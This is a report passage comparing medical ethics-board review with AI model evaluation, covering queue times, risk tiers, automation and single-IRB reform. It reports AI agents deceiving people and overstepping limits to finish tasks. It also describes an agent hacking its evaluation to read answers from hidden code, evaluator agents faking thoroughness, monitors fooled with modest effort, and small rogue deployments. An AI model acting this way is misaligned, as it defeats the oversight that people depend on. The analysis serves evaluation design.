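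A developer that waits for all four can also be delayed by any one of them. If each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 41%. Parallel teams may compete for the same rate-limited connection and the same few engineers who can answer their questions. One team's discovery can also undermine the others' work. For example, if the alignment team finds that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the other three may have to start again. A few days of shared checks before the teams split up would catch some of these problems, but would delay the start slightly.

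### Publishing waiting times

Published waiting times help applicants plan and show funders where queues are growing, but they are easy to misread when there are few cases. At UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas, the median for new full-board studies was 49 days in September 2024, 85 in October and 49 again in November. Boston University's median of 22 days covers only nine studies, which took from 1 to 109 days. An applicant who planned for 22 days would have about an even chance of being late, so the university also publishes the time within which it finishes three-quarters of its reviews, 41 days.

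Changing the definition of turnaround time can also change the reported figures. AAHRPP used to measure from a complete submission, but University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* explains that from the 2024 figures onwards it measures from the researcher's first submission. An office could appear to slow down that year without changing how it works. Minnesota had been publishing both measures.

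Most AI evaluators do too few reviews for a yearly median turnaround time to mean much. They could instead publish the dates of each review and the number of requests they declined and reviews they left incomplete. If developers object that this reveals their release plans, the evaluator could wait until the model is public. A bigger danger is that developers will use the figures to pick the fastest evaluator. Sponsors of medical research were already shopping around among IRBs in 1998, when independent boards often finished an initial review in little more than a week and academic boards rarely finished one within a month. An evaluator that publishes its speed should therefore also publish how many staff days and test attempts went into each review, so that readers can tell whether a fast review was thorough.

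## Reducing the work per review through risk tiers, reuse and automation

Spare capacity is expensive, so reviewers also look for cases that need less work. IRBs sort protocols into three tiers by risk. AI evaluators have no agreed tiers, but they already save work by relying on earlier reviews, on developers' own tests and increasingly on AI models.

### How ethics boards sort studies

The main dividing line is "minimal risk", meaning participants face no more harm or discomfort than in daily life or a routine examination. Walch-Patterson (2020), in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review*, describes three tiers. A study above minimal risk goes to the full committee. A minimal-risk study can get expedited review if it also fits a category on a federal list. One experienced committee member can then approve it without a meeting, but the researcher still has to meet the consent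 rules and get changes approved. The lowest-risk studies, such as anonymous surveys, are exempt from most of the rules, including those on consent and yearly review.

Somebody still has to decide whether a study is exempt. *Resident Research in Emergency Medicine*, a guide for trainee doctors, says the IRB should do this, not the investigator. In CSU Bakersfield's *3 Levels of IRB Review*, a staff coordinator handles exempt studies and two board members handle expedited ones. Other universities leave more of the decision to researchers. Agapito, Ng and colleagues went through an "exempt self-determination process" at the University of California, Irvine, for a study of young cancer survivors that used records without identifying information.

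The 2018 revision of the Common Rule, which took effect in January 2019, was meant to move more studies into the light tiers. Federal officials first proposed "exclusions", kinds of work that would need no review, but dropped the idea after commenters asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how to document it. They instead raised the number of exempt categories from six to eight. One new category covers harmless experiments on adults, such as comparing students' test performance with music and in silence. Some studies that record participants' identities can now be exempt after a "limited IRB review", in which the chair or a delegate checks only privacy and confidentiality. The revision also ended yearly re-review of studies eligible for expedited review, unless the board decides otherwise, according to a summary by the health system Geisinger.

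Walch-Patterson doubts that this made sorting easier. She thinks a reviewer given a survey that records names could reasonably declare it exempt, give it expedited review or ask the researcher for more information. A new tier saves work on cases that clearly belong in it, but it also gives reviewers another boundary to disagree about.

The UK has a lighter route, called proportionate review, for studies that raise "no material ethical issues". A sub-committee considers the application by email or online instead of at a full meeting. The Health Research Authority's *Proportionate Review* (2026) gives a target of 21 days for a decision, compared with 60 for ethics committee reviews in general. Some studies can't use this route, however simple they are. The *No Material Ethical Issues Tool*, an older British guide, requires full committee review for every trial of an investigational drug and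 all research in prisons.

### How much time sorting saves

*A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico and colleagues, 2021) collected figures on 822 pandemic protocols from 11 institutions and compared them with an earlier survey of 55 accredited institutions. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* gives older figures for a single medical institution. The table shows these figures alongside Boston University's latest results.

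| Days to a decision | Full committee | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 accredited institutions (mean) | 40.3 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| COVID-19 protocols, spring 2020 (mean) | 15.8 | 15.4 | 10.8 |
| One medical institution (mean) | 60 | 51 | not given |
| Boston University, third quarter of 2026 (median) | 22 | 5 | 7 |

Expedited review took half as long as full review in the survey but saved almost no time on the pandemic protocols. Most boards in the pandemic study prioritized COVID-19 research, and almost half held extra meetings. Much of the usual difference is therefore probably time spent waiting for the committee to meet. Simple studies would also get through a full committee faster than complicated ones, so the table overstates how much time sorting itself saves.

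In Britain, proportionate review, a lighter route to ethics approval, took a median of 20 days in 2025. The Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* (2026) puts the median for ethics committee reviews that year at 28 or 29 days, depending on who sponsored the study. But studies that had proportionate review and also needed the authority's approval to run in the health service took a median of 45 days in total.

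These figures are all in calendar days. The hours of reviewers' time each tier takes would be more useful to a planner, but the best evidence on that is indirect. Only 5% of the COVID-19 protocols and 9 of Boston University's 122 new studies went to a full committee. Even if the light tiers save only a little time per study, they keep more than nine-tenths of the studies off the committee's agenda.

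### How often studies end up in the wrong tier

Sorting can mistakenly send a harmless study to the full committee, which wastes time, or a risky one to the light tier, which may hurt someone. Nearly all the evidence is about the first mistake. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* argues that boards underuse the exempt category, which suits most social and behavioural research. In the STAR-2 study by Patel and colleagues, two of the 14 hospitals sent a low-risk protocol to the full committee.

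The Israeli military has a preparatory stage that sorts research proposals before its IRB sees them. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* reports that from 2013 to 2015 this stage handled 377 proposals. It waived review for 35, turned away 13 and sent 329 to the board, which found that eight of them (2.4%) hadn't needed its approval. This error rate covers only unnecessary referrals. The board didn't see the 35 waived studies, so we can't tell from these figures whether any of them was risky.

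Applicants also misjudge which route their studies qualify for. The *Proportionate Review toolkit*, a five-minute questionnaire for British researchers, exists because many applications for the light route didn't qualify and were delayed by having to move to a full committee. The light route's share of all ethics reviews fell from 33% in 2018 to 21% in 2022, partly because the authority worked to get studies onto the right route, and then rose to 30% in 2025. A falling share can therefore mean that sorting has improved.

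To find risky studies in the light tier, a board would have to give a random sample of its light-tier cases a full review as well. Without this check, the board will hear from annoyed researchers when low-risk studies get a full review, but it may never hear about risky studies that got only a light one.

### Tiers for AI models

An evaluator could give models a short capability test and fully review only those that score above a threshold. This would direct effort towards the models that could do the most damage. But the screening test has to be good enough to detect danger, and a quick test tends to underestimate a model for the same reasons that a rushed review does. The evaluator should also run the test rather than leave it to the developer, just as the IRB, not the investigator, decides whether a study is exempt.

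A single capability score would also hide differences among a model's abilities. In early 2026, METR found that AI agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A model with these abilities might need a full review for cyberattacks and only a light one for sabotage, so it makes more sense to assign a tier for each risk area.

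Sorting by deployment is easier, because a developer knows before any testing whether it plans to offer a chatbot, sell an agent that can use a customer's passwords or publish the model's weights. Published weights deserve the heaviest review, since nobody can recall them. But deployments change, and a model that got a light review as a chatbot may be running as an agent a month later. Tiers based on public exposure would also put a model used only inside the company at the bottom, although some of the worst risks may start with internal use.

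The two methods could be combined, with a British-style list of cases that always get a full review, such as any release of weights by a frontier developer. The list would need frequent revision. eCFR's *Expedited review procedures for certain kinds of research* requires the US health secretary to re-evaluate the categories for expedited review at least every eight years, which would be far too slow for AI.

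How strict the screening should be is a quantitative question. Suppose that 12 of the 120 reviews a year in the earlier example involve a serious danger. A full review takes six person-months and a light one takes one. The cut-offs below are hypothetical.

| Screening | Full reviews | Light reviews | Dangerous cases in the light tier | Person-months | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0 | 0 | 720 | 0 |
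| Cautious | 60 | 60 | 1 | 420 | 300 |
| Moderate | 36 | 84 | 2 | 300 | 420 |
| Loose | 18 | 102 | 4 | 210 | 510 |

Cautious screening saves 300 person-months and sends one dangerous model to the light tier. Moderate screening saves another 120 person-months but sends a second dangerous model there. Loose screening saves only 90 more and sends two more, which works out to 45 person-months saved for each. At $25,000 per person-month, that is about $1.1 million for each extra dangerous model given only a light review, which looks like a bad bargain if the danger is a biological weapon. Light reviews will catch some of these models, so the table shows the most that the evaluator could miss because of sorting.

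Random checks would eventually reveal that the screening is too loose, but too slowly to protect anyone from a particular model. If the evaluator picked 8 of the 84 light cases under moderate screening for a full review, it would have an 18% chance of picking at least one of the two dangerous ones. Over five years at the same rate, that chance would rise to about 63%.

### Reusing earlier reviews and developers' tests

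A model that differs little from one already tested seems a good candidate for lighter review. IRBs can expedite minor changes to approved research, and the EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption for models at least as safe as one already reviewed. The evaluator could rerun its automated tests and start a full review only if the results differed from the earlier model's.

But small differences add up. If each new model can be up to 5% more capable than the one before and still count as a near copy, then after ten steps the latest model could be 63% more capable than the last one to get a full review. Comparing each model with the last fully reviewed one would solve this. But further training can also change a model's behaviour without changing its capabilities much. A model that scores almost the same as its predecessor on every benchmark may still have learned to cheat, so the light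 review also needs some tests of behaviour.

Evaluators can also save work by reviewing the developer's evidence instead of repeating its tests. Ethics committees work entirely this way. The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026) says that committees take what applicants tell them "on trust" and do not investigate whether it is true.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is a good test of how far this approach can go. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not think the report's evidence supported this, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also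 counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR eventually agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So it could settle the question only because someone outside Anthropic had tested the model. Document review found flaws that more testing would have missed, such as the miscounted answer. But if every evaluator only reviewed documents, there would soon be no outside test results to check those documents against.

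### Assessing a whole company at intervals

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the four-company exercise described earlier, covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR had access to the companies' internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and the companies shared non-public information about the pace of progress. METR showed them a draft of the public report a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response.

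To judge whether the companies' AI agents could start a rogue deployment, METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of what their agents did. It assessed motive using incidents from system cards, private reports from the companies and its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

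The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models had to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, so monitoring that text was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of bad behaviour, but their quality varied. The METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attack almost immediately, and hiding its planning would be much harder for a model than it was for the researcher.

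METR's warning covered only small rogue deployments. Agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running despite a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This conclusion is stronger than what a pre-release test usually gives, because it puts an upper limit on the danger and takes the company's defences into account. METR says its broad access let it leave out caveats that its earlier projects had needed. When assessments happen at fixed intervals, a company also can't avoid one by renaming a model.

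METR's exercise also has serious limits. Each company could withdraw silently, and could redact or anonymise its non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It set a fairly high bar for objecting, and several details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a reader can't tell whose monitoring was weakest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does compare them, and gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. None of those three took part in METR's exercise, so a voluntary assessment may miss the companies that most need one.

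Another problem is that assessments can quickly go out of date. METR published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and said the danger was growing by the month. The index suggests that companies' practices can also change quickly. Since the previous edition, xAI has fallen from fourth place to seventh, and Meta has risen from sixth to fourth.

Whether company assessments save work depends on what they replace. For a developer with six releases a year, replacing all six release reviews with two company assessments would save work only if each assessment took less than three times as long as a release review. METR's exercise dealt with misaligned agents and left other risks, such as biological weapons, to other reviews. It could replace some of the alignment testing before each release, but using it to replace the release reviews entirely would leave those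 other risks unexamined.

### Language models that screen ethics applications

Much of an IRB office's work is checking whether applications are complete and consistent, which looks like a suitable task for a language model. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models on a board's own past decisions and policies. The model would do the first checks and flag inconsistencies, and people would still make the difficult judgments and the final decision. The idea has some appeal because many boards have no searchable record of their decisions. But a model trained on past decisions will also learn the mistakes in them. If a board has always sent a certain kind of risky study to the light tier, the model would do the same.

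Test results so far cover narrower tasks. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o extracted key facts from Japanese research protocols and consent forms, ten times per task. Both models were fully accurate in every run on study design and on the risks and benefits to participants. On study aims and background, GPT-4o was fully accurate in eight runs and GPT-4 in three, and the rest were partly accurate. One error shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", dropping the part of the name that marks the drug as a biosimilar, a close copy of the original.

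GPT-4o's answers were much more consistent with a detailed prompt. It listed the same two benefits to participants in all ten runs, compared with between three and eight when the prompt was ordinary. The longer lists included compensation for health risks, which isn't really a benefit of taking part.

This is weak evidence that a model can be trusted with real applications. One person did all the scoring, and nobody compared the models with human reviewers. Ten runs of the same task are better evidence of a model's consistency than of its accuracy on a new protocol. The study tested whether the models could find information, not whether they could judge it. Both models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably score higher, but the study's design would still have these weaknesses.

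*Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, from 2026, tested GPT-4.1 on a harder task, determining from a trial's consent form whether others may reuse the trial's data. Software split each form into pieces and gave the model the relevant ones. Average accuracy was 79.6% with pieces of 500 tokens and 81.6% with pieces of 2,000. The expert evaluators were co-authors, so they had a stake in the result. If a form needed ten such answers and the errors were independent, the model would get all ten right about 13% of the time at the higher accuracy. It could show a human reviewer where to look, but it is far too inaccurate to replace the reviewer.

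Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that reviewers will think less carefully if they believe a machine has already done the hard part. How much this matters depends on the model's task. If a model overlooks a missing attachment, somebody will probably notice later, but if it wrongly labels a study exempt, there may be no later review in which to catch the mistake.

### AI agents that run and grade evaluations

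AI evaluators can automate more of their work than ethics boards can, because much of it is running tests. Tools such as METR's Hawk can already run tests in bulk, and agents can set up test environments, try different prompts and read thousands of transcripts that no human team would have time for. Agents do best when results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs.

Automated grading works less well when the model under test cheats. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation. A grader that only compares the output with the expected answer would have given GPT-5.6 Sol full marks for extracting that answer from hidden source code. To catch this, a person or another model has to read the steps the agent took.

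Agents used as evaluators can cheat too. If agents often pretend to have finished hard tasks, one told to search 10,000 transcripts for sabotage may read a few hundred and report that it found nothing. METR and Redwood Research had already found AI agents unreliable for this kind of analysis when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The most worrying failure is a blind spot that the judge shares with the model it judges. Two language models may have learned from much the same text, or one may have learned from the other's output. If training has taught both of them that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the judge will read a transcript of the shortcut and pass it. Adding a second, similar judge then does little good. If each judge misses a share p of the bad runs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

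share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of bad runs. If their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), only 1% of bad runs get past both. That share rises to 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% with a correlation of 1, where the second judge adds nothing. An evaluator that assumed independence would underestimate the share by a factor of 5.5 in the second case and 10 in the third.

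Evaluators can measure this by planting known bad runs and counting how many get past both judges. This works only for kinds of misbehaviour somebody has already thought of, so people also need to read a random sample of the runs the judges passed. Using a judge from another developer should lower the correlation, but few companies will want to send an unreleased model's transcripts to a competitor. Fukataki and colleagues describe the same difficulty in ethics review, where protocols are too confidential for commercial cloud models. An open-weight model running on the developer's own computers would keep the transcripts private, but it might be weaker than the model it judges.

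## What happened when one ethics board replaced many

Lighter tiers and automation save work within each review, and reviewers can save more by not reviewing the same study several times. An American trial at 20 hospitals used to need approval from as many as 20 IRBs, all reading the same protocol. Most federally funded multi-site studies must now use a single IRB. Nobody ran this change as an experiment, so most of the evidence on whether it saved time comes from small or lopsided comparisons.

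### Why duplicate reviews got the blame

Hahn, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) describe in *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* how the United States built up thousands of local boards over about 40 years. As multi-site trials became more common, each hospital's board still fully reviewed protocols that other boards were also reviewing.

The obvious complaint was that researchers wasted effort applying to each board and answering its questions. McCausland, Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, make the same complaint about Ireland. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, cite an American estimate of $107,544 for the direct costs of review ($82,610 in board fees and $24,934 in labour). The estimate comes from a paper on local review of a multi-site trial, so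 it probably covers many boards' work.

Duplicate review could also produce contradictory decisions. If boards asked for different changes to the same consent form, participants in one trial got different information depending on their hospital. Flynn, Hahn and colleagues see no ethical justification for such differences (*Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States*, 2013). Jerry Menikoff, who directed the federal Office for Human Research Protections, argued in 2010 that using many boards might make participants less safe by spreading responsibility too widely. When 20 boards review a protocol, each can assume that another will catch a serious flaw.

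The evidence that duplicate review caused long delays was weaker. Boards can work at the same time, so 20 reviews of two months each may take little more than two months, and hospitals with fast boards can start before the others finish. In the STAR-2 study described earlier, the boards accounted for only about 16% of the time between receiving the study kit and starting. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) leaves open whether redundant reviews were ever the reason trials started slowly.

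### How a single IRB works

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency that supports the research chooses the single board, or the lead institution proposes one for the agency to accept. It can be a university's board, a federal board or an independent IRB. Many lead researchers don't know about the single-board requirement, or wrongly assume that their own university's board will serve, and find out just before the study is due to start.

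Each site then signs a reliance agreement, the contract that divides duties between the site and the reviewing IRB. Negotiating a new contract for every study would be slow, so a federally funded project launched a standard one, SMART IRB, in 2016. After signing it once, an institution can rely on any other signatory's board or review studies for that signatory. More than 1,300 institutions have joined, according to Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial*. The parties still settle a few terms, such as insurance, for each study. Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, report that sites using IREx, a web platform for managing shared reviews, typically accept the terms within two days of opening a study.

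Sites in StrokeNet, a federally funded network for stroke trials, took longer to renew their agreements to use a single ethics board than to sign the original ones. The network has used the University of Cincinnati's board since its first study in 2014. Its 25 regional centres took a median of 30 days to sign the original reliance agreement, and the first 161 trial sites took 27. Renewing the agreements before some of them expired in 2023 took an average of more than 100 days. Linke and colleagues think sites put off renewing because the old agreements were still valid, and many of the listed contacts were out of date. Of 371 sites approached, 211 chose the SMART IRB agreement, 43 couldn't or wouldn't join it, and 117 signed nothing, mostly because they weren't taking part in any StrokeNet study.

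The reviewing IRB approves the protocol and a model consent form, and then adds the other sites. In StrokeNet, each additional hospital must first supply information about its "local context", meaning anything about the place that could affect whether the study is acceptable there. The hospital then usually gets expedited review, even if the protocol needed the full board.

IREx collects this information in three parts. An institutional profile records facts that rarely change, such as the state's age of majority and the wording it requires in consent forms. The site's research protection office fills in a second form for each study, which covers matters such as conflicts of interest. The local lead researcher fills in a third, which explains anything the site will do differently from the protocol.

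Boards still disagree about what counts as local context. *Local context review by single institutional review boards* lists five possible goals for reviewing it: protecting local participants, complying with local law, checking that the study is feasible, improving the quality of the research, and ensuring procedural justice. A board that pursues all five will ask each site for far more information than a board that pursues only the first two.

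When a single IRB takes over ethical review, the hospital keeps the other duties its IRB office used to handle. It remains responsible for safeguarding participants at its own site, trains its researchers, checks their credentials, manages most conflicts of interest and arranges other reviews, such as radiation safety. Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 people at six institutions that did not routinely use central boards. They found that much of the resistance to these boards came from confusing the hospital's duties with ethical review, because the same office had always handled both.

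Dividing duties badly creates extra work for everyone. StrokeNet's board used to approve every staff change at every site, and in a sample of ten sites from one trial, staff changes made up 29 of the 48 changes it approved. It now reviews only lead researchers and staff who declare a conflict of interest, and leaves the rest to the hospitals. Discipline is harder to divide because the single IRB can act against a study if a researcher breaks the rules, but only the researcher's employer has authority over the researcher. The employer may have to act on another institution's findings without seeing all the evidence.

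### When single review became compulsory

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, announced its single-IRB policy in 2016 and, after a postponement, put it into effect on 25 January 2018. The revised Common Rule extended the requirement to most other federally supported multi-site research on 20 January 2020. The rule exempts studies for which another law, including tribal law, requires more than one review.

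The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its separate rules to company-funded trials too. Under its existing rule, *Cooperative research* (1981) in the Code of Federal Regulations, institutions "may" rely on another board. On 28 September 2022, the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed making this compulsory for the American part of a multi-site study, with some exceptions. The FDA estimated that the change would require spending at least $165 million in at least one year.

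The proposal was still unfinished in the summer of 2026. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) describes a 22 June government roadmap that lists the requirement as a potential future rule. Two days later, BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that formal rulemaking can take more than a year.

Company-funded trials without federal support can still use a separate ethics board at each site. In August, the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *The Foundation’s Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States* (2026) listed a "Single IRB Rule" under final actions and guidance, drawing partly on the government's regulatory agenda. LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the agenda lists what agencies expect to do in the next 12 months, so the listing is evidence of a planned rule, not one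 in force.

### Comparisons that favour a single board

INVESTED, a trial of two influenza vaccines, gives the most direct comparison. During its first year, some sites agreed to try the SMART IRB model while it was still being developed. *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* (Vardeny, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 13 sites that ceded review got approval in an average of 81 days, compared with 121 days for a site that kept its own review. The sites that ceded review also enrolled their first participant sooner, after 126 days compared with 149.

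The comparison group is a single hospital, so the 40-day difference could reflect one slow office. The 13 sites had also agreed to try the new model, and their institutions were probably more willing than most to make it work. Vardeny and colleagues also compared the 13 sites with published averages for academic medical centres, which were 103 days to approval and 169 days to first enrolment. This makes the result less dependent on one hospital, but the averages come from other trials, which may have been harder to review.

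Single review also cost more than local review was estimated to cost. Local review had no established cost figures, so this comparison is uncertain too. Only 47% of the people surveyed were satisfied or very satisfied with the new arrangement.

A larger study looked at the central board that the National Cancer Institute set up in 2001 for its late-stage cancer trials. For the study, which appeared in print in 2010, the health economist Todd Wagner and colleagues surveyed research staff and IRB staff at sites that used the board and sites that didn't. Trials started just over a month sooner, on average, with the central board, according to NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009).

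Each initial review also saved the site $717, about half of it in researchers' time and the rest in IRB staff time. Technology Networks' *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* reports that the central board still cost the institute a net $55,000 a month. To break even, the board would have needed about 77 more initial reviews a month if those reviews had cost it nothing (55,000 / 717), and more in practice because each one adds some cost. As in the earlier budget, a higher volume would have spread the fixed costs over more reviews.

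Wagner's comparison has two main weaknesses. Sites chose whether to join, so those that joined may already have had faster offices. And only 60% of the research staff and 42% of the IRB staff replied, so the people with the strongest opinions may have been over-represented.

Flynn and colleagues say the institute's board worked more like "facilitated" review than a single IRB in today's sense. In facilitated review, a central board shares its review with local boards to make their own reviews easier. Wagner's result is therefore evidence that sharing a review saves time, but not that local boards should stop reviewing.

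The largest reported difference comes from company-sponsored trials. Abbott and colleagues (2013) looked back at the start-up times of drug and device trials. Boards acting for other institutions reached decisions in 20% of the time local boards took, according to *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* (Hunter, Willson and colleagues, 2024).

The two groups of sites probably differed in more than their boards. A private clinic without an IRB can use an outside board immediately, whereas a university hospital usually has its own board and slower procedures in general. Abbott and colleagues found that drug companies used academic sites more often, device companies used hospitals more often, and shared boards were more common in drug trials. Without adjusting for the type of site and product, we can't tell how much of the difference the boards caused.

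Even if the boards were responsible for all of it, their review was not the slowest step. Contract negotiation took a median of 86 days for device trials and 53 for drug trials, compared with 68 and 48 days for IRB processing. When the two run in parallel, the hospital still has to wait for the contract even if the board finishes sooner.

### Where the time and work went

SACHRP, the federal advisory committee on human research protections, called a single-IRB mandate premature in its 2015 *Recommendations Regarding the Draft NIH Policy*. It supported voluntary use but warned that both the institutions reviewing studies and those relying on their reviews would need new procedures, agreements and computer systems. NIH had cited only one paper, Wagner's, for the claim that single review was cheaper. SACHRP objected that Wagner had studied a national board, which is different from one university's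 board reviewing for many others. It wanted NIH to collect better data first and pay researchers extra to try single review.

Data from Serdoz and colleagues suggest that the committee was largely right about the work. On IREx, single IRBs took a median of 33 days to approve the lead site and 12 days to approve a relying site after it submitted. But in 2020 the median time between the lead site's approval and a relying site's submission was 108 days. Adding these medians gives a rough total of 153 days, of which the single IRB accounted for 45, less than a third.

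The relying sites' research offices needed a median of 17 days for their own checks, and the lead team needed 16 to prepare a site's submission. That leaves about 75 of the 108 days, and Serdoz and colleagues think local researchers spent much of that time working out their institution's reliance procedure and preparing the paperwork. The pandemic probably made 2020 unusual. The process was also getting faster. In a federal network with three single IRBs, the median time from inviting a site to its submission fell from 147 days in 2018 to 95 in 2021.

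Hunter and colleagues followed a small company's trial of a monitor for children at four hospitals. The shared IRB took 42 weeks to give its first approval, then an average of four weeks to approve each later hospital. (The paper's discussion gives the first figure as 11 months, although 42 weeks is closer to ten.) A shared board can add sites quickly once it knows a study, but processing at the hospitals' own IRBs took an average of 14 weeks.

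A single board can therefore save work and still delay a trial. Suppose four hospitals could each do a full review in 14 weeks. That would take 56 weeks of processing in total, but if the hospitals worked at the same time, all would finish after 14 weeks. With the shared board, the total falls to 42 + 3 × 4 = 54 weeks, but the last three hospitals get approval only after 46 weeks. Adding hospitals would save more work but would not remove the initial delay.

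This is one company's experience at four hospitals, partly during the pandemic, and nobody recorded why the first approval took so long. The IRBs were also not the main obstacle. It took an average of 64 weeks to get from first contact with a hospital to its first patient. Contract talks averaged 41 weeks and budget talks 36, with some overlap.

Evaluations since 2023 have found many of the same problems. Green and colleagues report on a 2022 workshop with 63 outside participants from 47 organisations. Most relying institutions still required an internal submission. Some kept this short, but others in effect did a second full review. A short check is reasonable because hospitals need to know what research is happening on their premises and whether they have the nurses and equipment for it. Checking the federal approval criteria again defeats the purpose of having a single board do the review.

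*ACTIV trials*, which draws lessons from a group of COVID-19 studies, reports the same problem. Many American sites added their own IRB reviews, resource assessments or approvals of publicity material, even though the trials had to use a single IRB and institutions were prioritizing COVID-19 research.

Workshop participants also said that single review had moved work to the lead research team, which now has to pass information between the board and every site. Most teams have neither the training nor the staff for this. Some participants wanted exemptions for low-risk studies, because most institutions can approve these through expedited review in under two weeks, and coordinating a single review may take more work than it saves. The organizers invited people who already worked on single review and asked them about barriers, so the discussion was bound to cover more failures than successes.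 Even so, according to the paper, institutions did not yet have the systems to test whether trials now routinely start sooner.

StrokeNet's experience over ten years has been more favourable. One board has handled 13 main trials and five smaller related studies, and over 800 sites have signed its reliance agreement. The board simplified its forms, trained all the university's review staff to handle StrokeNet cases and appointed a liaison officer as the main contact. But Linke and colleagues, several of whom work at the university, had no comparison group and have not yet analysed how long sites wait for approval. They acknowledge that protocols may take longer than at independent IRBs.

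StrokeNet also shows that a single board can run out of capacity. A public university can't easily hire staff when work increases, so in 2020 the network added an independent IRB, which now oversees four of the main trials and one related study.

The workshop's most serious worry was that a distant board might miss something. If a trial compares a new treatment with usual care, and usual care differs between hospitals, then the extra risk of joining differs too, but the board won't know this unless it asks or a hospital tells it. The board could also approve something that breaks a state's law. Serdoz and colleagues had heard of researchers who began a study after their own institution completed the local-context forms, not realizing that the single IRB still had to approve it. This mistake could expose participants to a study that no board had approved for that hospital.

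### Why central review looked slower in Europe

CENTER-TBI, an observational study of traumatic brain injury, seems to contradict the American results. Timmers and colleagues collected approval records from 66 hospitals in 18 countries, all of which had submitted the same protocol. The median time to full approval was 138 days where the protocol went first to a central board and 50 days where it went only to a local board. The table divides the central group by what happened after central review.

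| Route to approval | Hospitals with data | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| One central approval covers the whole country | 16 | 98 |
| Central approval, then a short local check | 15 | 104 |
| Central approval, then a full local review | 17 | 189 |
| Local approval only | 10 | 50 |

Only the first of these central routes resembles the single IRB that American rules intend. The slowest route added a full local review to the central one, which is the duplication that single review is supposed to remove, so much of the 138 days reflects two stages of review. But even the purely national route took about twice as long as local approval.

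The remaining difference could come from the countries rather than the type of board, because each country used only one route. In Serbia and Romania, which had one hospital each, local boards approved the study in a day. Leaving them out raises the local median from 50 days to about 60. In Spain, which also used local boards, three hospitals waited 69, 179 and 349 days. The local group had so few hospitals that a different mix of countries could easily have changed the result.

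Timmers and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0074 for the difference between central and local review, which probably overstates the evidence because their test treats each hospital as a separate observation. All seven French hospitals waited 98 days because they shared one national approval, and the 16 hospitals in the first row depended on only five such approvals.

The researchers' own speed also affected how long approval took. In Norway, they accounted for 67% of the 233 days before approval, while in France the board accounted for 95% of the 98 days. Central boards asked for further rounds of answers on 73% of submissions, compared with 20% for local boards, which might mean that central boards were more careful, or only that they had more questions.

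Norway also shows the main risk of depending on one decision. All three of its hospitals waited 233 days, whereas with separate boards, one slow board would have delayed only one hospital.

### Letting sites choose how far to rely

The federated model is a middle option between one compulsory board and a full review at every site. The IRBs in a group may agree to accept one another's reviews, but each institution keeps its own board and can choose how far to rely on another. A hospital might accept another board's review of an ordinary drug trial but do its own for emergency research, where patients can't consent in advance and the FDA requires consultation with the local community.

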